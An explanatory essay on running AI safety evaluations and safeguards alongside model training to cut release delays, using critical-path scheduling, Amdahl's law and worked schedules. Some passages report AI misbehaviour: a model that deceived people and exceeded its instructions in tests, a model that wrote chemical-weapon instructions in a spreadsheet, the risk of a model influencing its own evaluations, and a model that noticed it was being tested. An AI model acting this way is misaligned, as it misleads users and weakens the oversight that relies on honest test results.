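# Running AI safety work in parallel with development to avoid delay

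## How safety work delays AI models and why developers try to move it earlier

Companies that build advanced AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities and add protections before people use it. This work can take from a few days to several months. Until it is finished, the company earns nothing from the model and its competitors catch up. Developers therefore try to do more of the work earlier, while the model is still in training, or alongside other tasks. This usually requires more money, staff and computing power, but using these extra resources does not delay the model.

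How much time this can save depends on which safety tasks can't start until the model is finished, and that depends on how developers build the model.

### From pretraining to release

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers start with *pretraining*, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. The pretrained model can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. *Later training* makes it usable, for example as an assistant that answers questions and declines harmful requests. Developers save copies of the model (*checkpoints*) throughout both stages. The version they mean to use or release is the *final candidate*. A company's own staff and systems often use it first (*internal deployment*), and customers get it at *public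 release*. OpenAI, for example, finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

Later training involves a lot of waiting, because most steps need the output of an earlier one and each usually needs some debugging. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, listed the steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Staff collect prompts and examples of good answers, and train the model on them. They then collect human comparisons between the model's answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, use its scores to train the first model further, and have people judge the result. The sequence took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, the company could reuse much of the data and code and finish in about three months.

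Safety work runs through all of these stages. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. A *safeguard* is a protection against misuse, theft or misbehaviour, such as a filter on requests for malware. Security work keeps outsiders from copying the weights, since a thief could run the model without filters. In the release decision, managers weigh the results and approve the model, restrict it or hold it back.

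Company policy partly settles when each of these happens. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies twelve developers had published by the end of that year. Nine of the twelve covered when or how often evaluations take place, typically during training, before deployment and after it. Nine also set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said in advance it will add protections. Under the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, a model with "High" capability needs security controls during development and safeguards before deployment, so unfinished safeguards would delay its release. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so unfinished safeguards would delay development itself.

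Some testing has to come late because behaviour changes from one version to the next. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. A developer who relied on results from an earlier version would have missed this increase.

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed delays at three stages. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the other two delays in remarks quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse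 classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of a model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson treats the six weeks as a delay to release as well, but pretraining seems the better reading because the forecaster Eli Lifland understood Amodei the same way in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and it makes sense to improve security before training produces weights that could be stolen.

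OpenAI's best-known delay of that autumn came in September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra at the release decision. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In alignment tests, the model deceived people more readily than its predecessors and was more inclined to exceed its instructions to get a task done (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Earlier tests might have exposed the problem sooner, but OpenAI would still have needed time to fix it.

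### Delay and the other costs of safety

*Calendar delay* is how much later a model is used or released than it would have been without safety work. The delay can differ between uses of the same model. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) cites research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that developers have many times run models internally without safeguards. Building those safeguards may delay release to customers by weeks without delaying use by the company's own engineers.

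Much of the delay comes from *serial work*, which cannot start until an earlier step finishes, even with more staff or computing. Ten more testers might shorten a two-week test of the final candidate to one week, but they cannot begin before the candidate exists. Serial work delays the release only if it is on the *critical path*, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the release date. If building the product around the model takes longer than the safety testing, for example, the testing adds no delay.

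An *up-front fixed cost* is money, staff time or computing that the developer spends before the model is ready, without delaying the model. Writing a test suite during pretraining is an example. The developer spends these resources whether the model turns out to be dangerous or harmless, and wastes most of them if the tests do not suit the finished model.

Safety measures can also make a model permanently slower, more expensive to run or less capable, and rescheduling the work doesn't prevent this. Leike suggests measuring the lasting effect by the extra computing a model needs to regain its lost performance. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one needs 100 per cent more. Sometimes safety work makes a model more useful. People preferred the answers of a small version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, to those of an ordinary GPT-3 more than a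 hundred times its size. Safeguards that block requests are more likely to make a model less useful. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that it had spent months improving the safeguards and that they still sometimes caught harmless requests, so customers had waited for a model that was slightly less useful.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the total extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.) The term goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the researcher Paul Christiano popularized it. Leike divides the tax into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax, which correspond closely to lasting cost, up-front cost and calendar delay.

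Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or by helping them agree that all will pay. The other is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are already easier to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align. Moving safety work earlier doesn't fit neatly into either response, because it reduces the delay but requires more money, and the total tax may well go up.

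The tax can also change as models improve. A *safety tax function* gives the safety spending a technology needs at each level of capability, as a share of capability spending. Suppose a developer has spent 100 units on capability and needs 10 on safety, a tax of 10 per cent. Capability spending then grows to 1,000. If the first 10 units bought a lasting solution, as error-correcting codes did for noisy signals, the tax falls to 1 per cent. If the problem grows with the technology, as computer security does, the developer may need 200 units, and the tax rises to 20 per cent. Mixed cases are likely, where the tax peaks while the problem is hard and then falls to a lower permanent level. The tax at each level of capability also depends on how much risk people will accept.

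OpenAI cut the time from nine months to three by repeating a known procedure with existing tools. But Leike warned that more capable models would at some point need different alignment techniques, so refining the existing procedure would not shorten the wait for those techniques.

### A toy case: an eight-week lead and ten weeks of safety work

A developer's *lead* is the time by which it is ahead of its closest rival. Suppose a developer has just finished training a model and knows that a rival will release a comparable one in eight weeks. The developer still has ten weeks of serial safety work to do. If it completes all this work before release, it will release two weeks after the rival. It could release first only by cutting the work short.

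Now suppose the developer had moved six of the ten weeks to before the end of training, by writing tests in advance, building filters early and trying both on checkpoints. Four weeks of work remain, and it releases four weeks ahead of the rival. In general,

lead at release = original lead − (serial safety work − weeks moved earlier).

Moving two weeks of safety work earlier would have produced a tie, and each further week moved would have added a week of lead. Working early costs more, because the team tests several checkpoints as well as the finished model and builds some safeguards the model may not need. The gain also shrinks if later training changes the model so much that the team must repeat some of the early work.

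The numbers are invented but the scale is realistic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reports. Safety policies also take leads over competitors into account. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic once committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

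Whether a four-week lead is worth the money depends on how much timing affects who wins. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. At one extreme, he imagines a system that improves itself so fast that the first project to build one gains control of the future. A rival system twice as capable and half the price would then lose if it took 100 days longer to build. At the other extreme, AI spreads through the economy over decades, and a few months hardly matter. A developer should spend almost any amount up front to avoid delay in the first case, but might do better to keep the money and wait in the second. Today's market lies somewhere between the two, since a developer loses sales with each week of delay but can still win customers with a late model.

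The toy case leaves out where the staff and computing come from. If the developer takes them from capability research, it may save weeks after training but lose weeks beforehand. If the early safety work makes training end three weeks late, the four-week lead shrinks to one. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author that includes this trade-off. In the model, competing developers each divide their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines their standing against rivals. New money or idle computing would reduce the trade-off.

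Conversely, a developer can postpone a training run and hardly slow its research. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, assuming that research continued during it. They estimated that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought the true figure was slightly higher. The estimate depends on their model of AI progress, but it is a reason not to assume that releasing a model earlier speeds up development by the same amount.

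Up-front costs are also a larger burden for small developers. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost about 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3, and thought that most of this was independent of the model's size, so a model ten times smaller would have taken a similar effort. If a fixed amount of alignment work costs a large developer 10 per cent of its model budget, a developer with a tenth of that budget would have to spend as much on alignment as on the model. Leike adds that in practice larger models justify larger safety teams, which narrows the gap. However, large companies can also reuse their tests and code on later models, which widens it. Moving work earlier may therefore suit the leading companies best, while a small developer with more time than money may prefer the delay.

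Published methods would lighten that burden, but rivals can use them as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts such copying as a benefit because it spreads good practice through the industry. For the developer in the toy case, publishing could help or hurt. If the rival's schedule already includes ten weeks of safety work after training, the rival can also save six weeks and release in week two, ahead of the developer's week four. If the rival had planned to skip the work because it took too long, it might decide to do a four-week version. It would then release in week twelve, which would restore the developer's eight-week lead.

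## Finding which safety tasks hold up a release

The developer in the toy case moved six of its ten weeks of safety work to before the end of training. To do this in practice, a developer needs to know which tasks set the release date and which of those could happen sooner. Engineers at a chemical company worked out a method for this in the 1950s. They listed the tasks, marked what each one depended on and found the critical path, which is the chain of dependent tasks that sets the finish date. A developer can do the same, then check whether each task on the path can start earlier, run alongside another task or take less time.

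Suppose a developer leaves all its safety work until it has a final candidate, then does one task at a time. The durations here are invented.

| Task | Days | What it needs before it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Building the evaluations | 25 | A list of the dangers to test for |
| In-house tests | 10 | The evaluations and a model to test |
| Outside tests | 20 | The evaluations and a model to test |
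| Fixing safeguards and retesting | 15 | The results of both sets of tests |
| Review and release decision | 5 | The results of the retests |

The work takes 75 days in all. A developer with the eight-week lead of the toy case would release 19 days after its rival.

### The critical path method

The chemical company DuPont wanted a better way to schedule construction. Its planners had been deciding the order of the jobs, their lengths, their costs and their dates all at once. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) split this into two steps. The planner first draws a diagram of the jobs, asking what comes immediately before each one, what comes immediately after it, and what can happen at the same time. The planner then adds durations and dates.

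To find the dates, the planner works forward through the diagram. Where several jobs lead to the same point, the last one to finish decides when the project can pass it:

earliest time of a point = the largest value, among the jobs leading to it, of (earliest start + duration).

The planner then works backward from the finish date to find the latest time at which each job can end without postponing the project. The spare time is the job's *float*:

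float = latest finish − earliest start − duration.

A job with no float is critical, and a day's delay to it delays the whole project by a day. Such jobs make up the critical path, which Kelley and Walker first called the "main chain". Kelley, Walker and Sayer recall in *The origins of CPM* (1989) that the name "critical path" came from the developers of PERT, a similar method for the US Navy's Polaris missile programme.

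In DuPont's first full test of the method, on a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10 per cent of the jobs were critical. Seven of the plan's 156 deliveries were critical, and the ordinary scheduling group had missed three of them. Kelley and Walker calculated that speeding up only the critical jobs could save the company two months at no extra cost, and two more for a 1 per cent rise in direct costs. They thought that a manager who did not know which jobs were critical would probably speed up everything, at many times the price. A company that responds to slow releases by hiring for every safety team makes the same mistake.

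DuPont did not use those calculations to run the project, but it did use the method for maintenance at its Louisville works, where the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93. Kelley and Walker attributed this mainly to better analysis, and expected faster work on the critical jobs to reduce the average to 78 hours. The evidence comes from the method's inventors and a single plant, but a cut of a quarter is large for a change that mostly reordered the work.

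The invented safety schedule is worse than the chemical plant's because all five of its tasks are critical, each waiting for the one before. The right-hand column of the table shows that some of this waiting is unnecessary.

The method works only if the list of dependencies is right. According to *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, unreasonably high float can mean that the planner has left out a dependency. For example, if a plan shows two months of float for the team that builds filters, the planner may have forgotten that outside testers need finished filters to attack.

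### Starting earlier and working side by side

Project managers have two standard ways to shorten a schedule. *Crashing* means adding staff or overtime to finish a task sooner, which usually costs more. *Fast-tracking* means overlapping tasks normally done in sequence, which often leads to rework. *Mission possible* quotes both definitions from the Project Management Institute.

The developer can begin with the overlaps that carry little risk. It can build the evaluations before the candidate is ready, because this work requires only a list of dangers and a rough idea of the model's abilities. If the developer finishes the evaluations during training, 50 days remain after the candidate is ready. The outside testers don't need the in-house results, so both groups can test at the same time. If they do, all the testing takes 20 days and the total falls to 40.

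Both groups have run the same tests on the same model without working any faster. The developer loses only the chance to point outside testers towards weaknesses its own staff found first.

The developer may have had a practical reason for running the tests one after the other, such as having too few engineers to support both at once. Kelley and Walker advise leaving such limits out of the diagram at first. Three jobs that share a crew can be done in six orders, and a planner who draws one of them as fixed never considers the others. But the planner must check the staffing before promising a date. A DuPont schedule needed 27 mechanics when only eight were available, and spreading out the work lengthened the critical path by about 20 per cent. If the two sets of safety tests compete for the same engineers or chips, the developer must pay for more of them or accept a schedule closer to 50 days.

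Once the tests run together, the in-house tests have ten days of float, so shortening them saves no time. Each day cut from the outside tests saves a day until both sets of tests take ten days. After that both are critical, and the developer has to shorten both to save more time. Walker told a questioner in 1959 that compressing a schedule adds critical paths and that the original one stays critical. The University of Waterloo therefore advises managers to look for the critical path again after every change and, if two paths have become equally long, to consider whether they can handle the risk of managing both.

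Parallel tasks also make average durations misleading. Suppose two sets of tests each independently take either 10 or 20 days, with equal chances. A planner who uses the averages will expect both to finish on day 15. But fixing cannot start until the slower set is done, and three times out of four at least one set takes 20 days. The average wait for both sets is therefore 17.5 days, and with five such sets it would be almost 20. Kelley and Walker criticised PERT for this error, which makes its calculated dates too early.

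### How much faster tests save

Instead of rearranging the work, the developer could automate its tests. The likely saving follows from Gene Amdahl's reply to engineers who expected large gains from joining many computer processors together. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were "housekeeping", which managed data and apparently had to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share, but he argued that housekeeping would still limit it to between five and seven times the speed of sequential processing.

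Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the rule named after him is usually written as a formula. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

remaining time = (1 − p) + p/s,

as a fraction of the original time. In the 75-day schedule, the in-house and outside tests take 30 days, so p is 0.4. A tenfold speed-up leaves 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, or 48 days. Merely doubling the speed of the tests would leave 60 days, and tests that took no time at all would leave 45. So the first doubling saves 15 days, while everything beyond a tenfold speed-up saves three at most.

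Building the evaluations early saved 25 days, almost as much as the tenfold speed-up, and required no new technology. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on speeding up parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. A safety team would similarly need to speed up fixing problems and making decisions along with testing.

The formula applies to tasks that follow one another and can mislead when some run in parallel, so a planner also needs the diagram. In the 40-day schedule, the outside tests take half the time. According to the formula, making them ten times faster should reduce the schedule to 0.55 of 40 days, or 22 days. It would actually take 30 days, because the in-house tests would still take ten days and would then hold up the fixing.

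The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work. A developer whose tests run ten times faster may choose to run ten times as many. It would then know more about the model but save no time, and it might find more problems to fix.

### When to act on unfinished results

So far the developer has started tasks early only when it already had the information to do them. It can save more time by starting with information that may still change, but it may then have to redo the work.

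*Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) quotes a car executive who compared working from preliminary information to planning a kitchen for an unbuilt house. The planning can't wait until the walls are up, but a planner who works from the architect's early sketches will probably have to redo it. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that such rework can take up to half of a project's engineering capacity and a third of its budget.

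Whether to start a later task before the earlier one finishes depends on two properties, evolution and sensitivity. *Evolution* is how quickly the information from the earlier task settles. *Sensitivity* is how much of the later task the team must redo when that information changes. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) built both into a model, and *Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities* (Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann, 2006) explains them clearly. Overlap works best when the information settles early and changes to it require little rework. The table gives the recommended approach for each combination, with a possible example from safety work.

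| | Changes are cheap to absorb | Changes are expensive to absorb |
|---|---|---|
| **Information settles early** | Start from early information, and finalise it early too. *Software for running the tests* | Finalise the information first, then start. *Security equipment sized to the model* |
| **Information settles late** | Start early and repeat the work as the information changes. *Automated tests of successive checkpoints* | Split the task and start only the parts that can safely go ahead. *Expert testing of the model's refusals* |

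Expert testing is difficult to do earlier because a model's refusals can change until the end of training and experts' time is expensive. But the developer can recruit the experts, arrange their contracts and write the test scenarios early, so that only the sessions with the model have to wait.

The evidence for the theory comes from manufacturing and construction. In *Accelerating Product Development by the Exchange of Preliminary Product Design Information* (1995), Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney warn that careless overlap can cause so much rework that the project takes longer. They modelled the design of car door panels at an American manufacturer and predicted that their suggested changes would cut development time by 27 per cent. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities* (1999), Terwiesch and Loch use data from 140 completed electronics projects and report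 that overlap helps more when a team can resolve its uncertainty early. This is discouraging for AI developers, since later training can change a model's behaviour shortly before release.

A team can use a preliminary result if it knows how exact the result is and how likely it is to stay the same. Terwiesch and colleagues, who spent four months following ten engineering decisions about the climate control system of a new German car, call these the *precision* and *stability* of early information. Suppose a checkpoint answers 62 per cent of a set of questions about dangerous viruses, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 85 per cent. The figure of 62 is precise but will probably change. A range of 55 to 75 is less precise but more likely to hold, and the safeguards team can conclude from it that the model will probably stay below the threshold.

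If the threshold were 70 per cent, the team could not tell from the range which outcome to expect. It could prepare for both, which Terwiesch and colleagues call *set-based* coordination, or work from its best guess and revise later, which they call *iterative* coordination. They favour the set-based approach when preparing for several outcomes takes little work or waiting for better information causes little disruption, and the iterative approach when waiting is disruptive and rework is easy. Guessing and revising suits a filter that engineers can adjust in an afternoon, while a filter that takes weeks to retrain might justify building two versions.

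Bogus and colleagues looked for further ways to make overlap safer by interviewing 16 designers of roads, water treatment plants and building systems and by drawing on earlier research. Before they know the final design, for instance, road engineers choose larger storm drains than they may need. A developer can similarly build safeguards for a more dangerous model than it expects. But if even the cautious guess proves too low, the team has to redesign and loses all the time it saved. Other designers freeze their main requirements early. A developer could likewise stop changing its training recipe sooner, though it might then release a less capable model.

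### Testing a checkpoint before the candidate is ready

The 40-day schedule still starts with 20 days of tests. The developer can do this testing earlier by having both groups test a late checkpoint while training continues. When the candidate is ready, the developer runs a short *confirmation test* to check whether the checkpoint results still hold. If this takes five days, the total falls to 25 days, with five for confirmation, 15 for fixing and five for review.

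The developer has to start much earlier to achieve this. It needs a checkpoint at least 20 days before the candidate and must start building the evaluations 25 days before that. An older checkpoint would give the testers more time but would resemble the candidate less.

How well a checkpoint represents the final model varies, so suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the model changes enough for the developer to repeat 20 days of tests. The expected total is then

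25 + 0.3 × 20 = 31 days.

In the bad case the work takes 45 days, five more than if the developer had waited for the candidate, because the confirmation test adds five days. Patrick Weaver, a project manager quoted in PMI's *On the right track*, similarly says that rework can cancel part of the time gained by fast-tracking.

Testing the checkpoint is still a good gamble on these numbers. It saves 15 days, but repeating the tests adds 20 days if the results don't hold, so it shortens the expected schedule if the chance of a repeat is below 15/20, or 75 per cent. The developer also has to pay for the extra tests, and it may care more about avoiding a late release than about the average schedule.

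The timing of the confirmation test matters a lot. If the developer discovered the change only after fixing the safeguards, and had to repeat that work too, it would lose 35 days in the bad case, and the expected total would be 35.5 days. Testing the checkpoint would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a repeat were below 43 per cent.

Finally, the developer automates the confirmation test and cuts it from five days to two. The expected total falls from 31 days to 28.

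| Change to the schedule | Days after the candidate is ready |
|---|---|
| All tasks in sequence | 75 |
| Build the evaluations during training | 50 |
| Run in-house and outside tests together | 40 |
| Test a late checkpoint, then confirm in 5 days | 25 |
| Include a 30% chance of repeating 20 days of tests | 31 expected (25 or 45) |
| Cut confirmation to 2 days | 28 expected (22 or 42) |

On these assumptions, seven in ten releases would take 22 days and the rest 42, for an average of 28. A company that promised customers a release on day 28 would be two weeks late 30% of the time. If it had an eight-week lead over its rival, it would still be ahead by 34 days after a 22-day release and by 14 after a 42-day one.

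Automation saved 27 days when the developer applied it to the original schedule, but only three as the last change. By then the developer had moved most of the testing off the critical path, so automation had little left to shorten.

If a developer could make every test ten times faster, including the outside ones, it might not need to test checkpoints to save time. If it also built its evaluations early and ran both sets of tests together, it would need two days for testing, 15 for fixing and five for review. That total is also 22 days, without the risk of having to repeat tests. But outside testing depends partly on people at other organisations, so it is harder to speed up tenfold than the developer's own automated tests.

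### Fixing, deciding and rework

Of the 28 expected days, fixing and retesting take 15, repeated tests take six, review takes five and the confirmation test takes two. Fixing and review still take 20 days, as in the original schedule, but their share of the total has risen from about a quarter to almost three quarters. When the model does not change, they take 20 of the 22 days. Even an instant confirmation test would save only two more days, while halving the time for fixing and retesting would save seven and a half.

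Fixing is also the hardest task to estimate, because the first attempt may not work. If one attempt in four failed and the team had to start again each time, the 15 days would become 20 on average. Rework is common in other kinds of engineering too. *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (2026) includes a survey of teams in the European Rover Challenge, a robotics competition. The teams most often reported rework between testing and integration (60.6 per cent), followed by rework from testing back to design (48.1 per cent). For an AI developer, going back to design could mean more training.

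The developer can start fixing some weaknesses in the safeguards before the release candidate is ready, because tests of a checkpoint also reveal them. It can shorten the review by agreeing in advance which results would lead it to release, restrict or withhold the model. If it finishes the review before the retests, it will be deciding on incomplete evidence.

To reduce rework, the developer can make a repeat less likely or make it shorter. Cutting the repeated tests from 20 days to 10 would save three days on average, the same as automating the confirmation test. It would also shorten the worst case by 10 days, compared with only three for the faster confirmation test. A developer that wants a dependable release date should therefore work on the repeat first.

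DuPont's maintenance crews at Louisville had a similar problem, because they didn't know exactly what a reactor needed until they opened it. But Kelley and Walker found that most of the jobs recurred in every shutdown. The planners prepared a library of schedules, usually fewer than 12, and picked the closest one each time. A safety team could likewise prepare one schedule for a candidate that needs no changes, another for one that needs a better filter and a third for one that needs more training. The Louisville crews could also fit small surprises into the float of the many noncritical jobs. The shortened safety schedule has no float after the candidate is ready, so every extra day of fixing delays the release by a day.

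## Preparing evaluations and safeguards before training ends

The hypothetical developer in the last section saved 25 days by building its evaluations during training, based on a rough idea of the model's future abilities. Real developers often misjudge those abilities, so their tests are too easy or measure the wrong thing. Even with good tests, a release may have to wait for safeguards, as Anthropic disclosed in November 2026.

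### From a feared harm to a finished test

The work starts with a harm, such as an amateur making a biological weapon. Experts describe how an attacker would attempt it and which steps most people fail at today. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls these steps *bottlenecks* in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on its members' practice. If novices usually fail at the laboratory work, for example, a model that could guide them through it would remove a bottleneck. Some harms are hard to describe in this way. In the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledges that it has a limited understanding of state weapons programmes, partly because outsiders can't get the information.

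Next, the developer sets the capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with such weapons. No test measures this directly, so the safety team must choose something it can score. The fastest option is to compare the new model with an older one on standard sets of questions, which takes days. Anthropic drew on such a comparison in May 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Testing for a bottleneck skill takes from a few days to a couple of weeks once the team has the model. The most realistic option is to have novices carry out a harmless version of the attack, some with the model's help and some without. This is so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum suggests doing it periodically to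 gauge the general danger, rather than for every release.

The team then calibrates the test by trying it on existing models and on people. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers some way behind the leaders, lists scores for BioLP-Bench, a test about biology laboratory protocols. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20 per cent, its later model o1 scored 33 per cent and the average expert scored 38.4 per cent. The test separates a weaker model from a stronger one, and the expert score allows both to be compared with people. But o1 was already close to the experts, so the test had little room left to measure improvement in the next model. There was much more room on eyeballvul, a test of finding flaws in software, where the better of the two models listed scored only 14.1 per cent.

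Human baselines take time to collect but don't require the new model. The team has to decide how expert the participants should be, how long they get, what they earn for good answers and whether they may search the internet. Anthropic measures its biology results against what people could do with the tools of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise as tools improve.

The developer also decides in advance which safeguards each result would require. METR's template lists these in a table, with different deadlines for different safeguards. Before developing a model that reaches the threshold for helping with chemical or biological weapons, the developer must be able to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders from stealing the weights. It has until public release to make its filters and refusals strong enough. Security is therefore more urgent, although a developer that thinks mainly about its release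 date may start with the filters.

Finally, the team reserves computing time, signs contracts with outside experts and arranges their access to the model. It may also write down its methods and scoring rules, so that nobody can change the pass mark after seeing the result. The Frontier Model Forum warns against following such a plan too rigidly, because teams often discover the flaws in a test only when they run it.

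| Step | Possible before the model exists | Has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and threshold | Expert accounts of an attack, and the level that counts as dangerous | Dangers that only the model's new abilities suggest |
| Test | Tasks, scoring and trial runs on older models | Finding the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability |
| Human baseline | Scores of experts and novices working alone | Scores of novices working with the model |
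| Safeguards | Security, and filters trained on older models' output | Attacks on the complete system, and repairs |
| Staff and computing | Contracts, accounts and reserved chips | The experts' sessions and their judgement |

The work needed to bring out a model's full ability is easy to underestimate. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental *scaffold* (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) as with the standard one. A team that had prepared only the standard scaffold would have badly underrated the model. Teams also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, since refusals hide ability. They can develop the training method for this on an older model, but then have to repeat the training on the new one.

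### Forecasting when a model will cross a threshold

A developer that prepares too late will have to wait, but starting too early risks building the wrong safeguards. In its template, METR therefore asks developers to fit *scaling laws*, which relate test scores to the computing used in training, and to estimate how much computing a model would need to cross each threshold.

Suppose a developer's last three models used 1, 4 and 16 units of computing and scored 20, 30 and 40 per cent on a test of a dangerous skill. Each fourfold increase has added ten points, so

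expected score = 20 + 10 × log₄(computing).

If the threshold is 60 per cent, the developer should expect to reach it at 4⁴ = 256 units of computing. The next model, with 64 units, should score about 50 per cent. If the developer quadruples its computing every year, the threshold is two years away, so work on safeguards that take nine months to build can wait another 15 months.

Better training methods can make this forecast wrong. If a new method made each unit of computing four times as effective, the 64-unit model would score 60 and cross the threshold a year early. METR's template accounts for this by using *effective compute*, which includes better methods as well as more chips. It requires full testing of any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. It also requires full testing at least every six months, because better tools can make an existing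 model more capable.

The choice of test affects the forecast too. Scores flatten as they approach 100 per cent, and if every existing model scores zero, there is no trend to fit. Some developers therefore give partial credit or use tasks of increasing difficulty, so they can measure progress long before a model can do the whole task.

The Frontier Model Forum describes research and safety teams meeting to identify the planned training runs most likely to produce a jump in ability because they use more computing power, a new design or a new type of input. During training, developers can track indicators that are easy to measure, such as how well the model predicts scientific text. If they expect a large jump, they can study the possible threats early, tighten monitoring or change the training data.

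The Forum calls the science of capability prediction "nascent", and three past models are a thin basis for a forecast. An error of a year would be serious if the developer used the forecast to skip a test, but much less so if the developer only used it to decide when to start work on a filter, since a filter finished a year early still works, perhaps with some retraining. Developers can also set the alert threshold below the level they think dangerous, as a safety buffer.

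### When a model outgrows its tests

Most of Anthropic's tests for catastrophic risks are *rule-out* tests, in which a low score shows that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that scores high may still lack the ability, but the test can't rule it out.

By February 2026, many of these tests were too easy for Opus 4.6. It solved almost all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. The automated tests of whether the model could help state biological weapons programmes were mostly too easy as well. Its scores had also roughly reached the level below which Anthropic could easily rule out that it could automate AI research.

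Anthropic had to rely on slower and more subjective evidence. For biology, it used expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. In one trial, people with access to the model did about twice as well as people without it, though the experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. For AI research, it relied mainly on employees' impressions of the model and a staff survey. When a model outgrows its automated tests, the schedule can therefore get longer as well as the evidence weaker, because people have to do work that software could have finished in days. The human trials took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model.

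The team also used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse results "under time pressure". Anthropic pointed out that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own tests, though the company did not think Opus 4.6 posed a significant risk of this. Debugging the software earlier on an older model would have left less to do in those last days.

Tests can also miss a weakness entirely. In a small pilot, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs, and the model used a spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Misuse of this kind was absent or much rarer in text conversations. Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the pilot, so the text-only tests had missed the problem in the earlier model. The Frontier Model Forum had suggested in 2025 that basic computer use might need no extra testing if it didn't expand what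 an attacker could do. It was writing about ability rather than refusals, but a safety team that followed the advice could have missed the spreadsheet problem.

Frequent releases make it harder to keep tests up to date. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that even Anthropic was now releasing models every month or two. If a new test takes four months to build, its designers have to build it for a model two to four releases ahead. Anthropic replaced some of its safeguard tests with harder ones for Opus 4.6 because the old ones were nearly exhausted. For Opus 4.8, three months later, it reported some cyber benchmarks for the first time. Automated test writing could make new tests faster to build.

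Thresholds also change. Anthropic (2026) lists new versions of its safety policy that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI was rewriting a safety document that mostly dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). After such a change, a team may have to recalibrate a finished test. Recalibration will be quicker if the team has kept the detailed answers from earlier runs, not just the pass/fail results.

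### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research is an independent organisation that tests AI models for deception and other signs of misalignment. Anthropic gave it an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so good results would have been weak evidence that the model was aligned.

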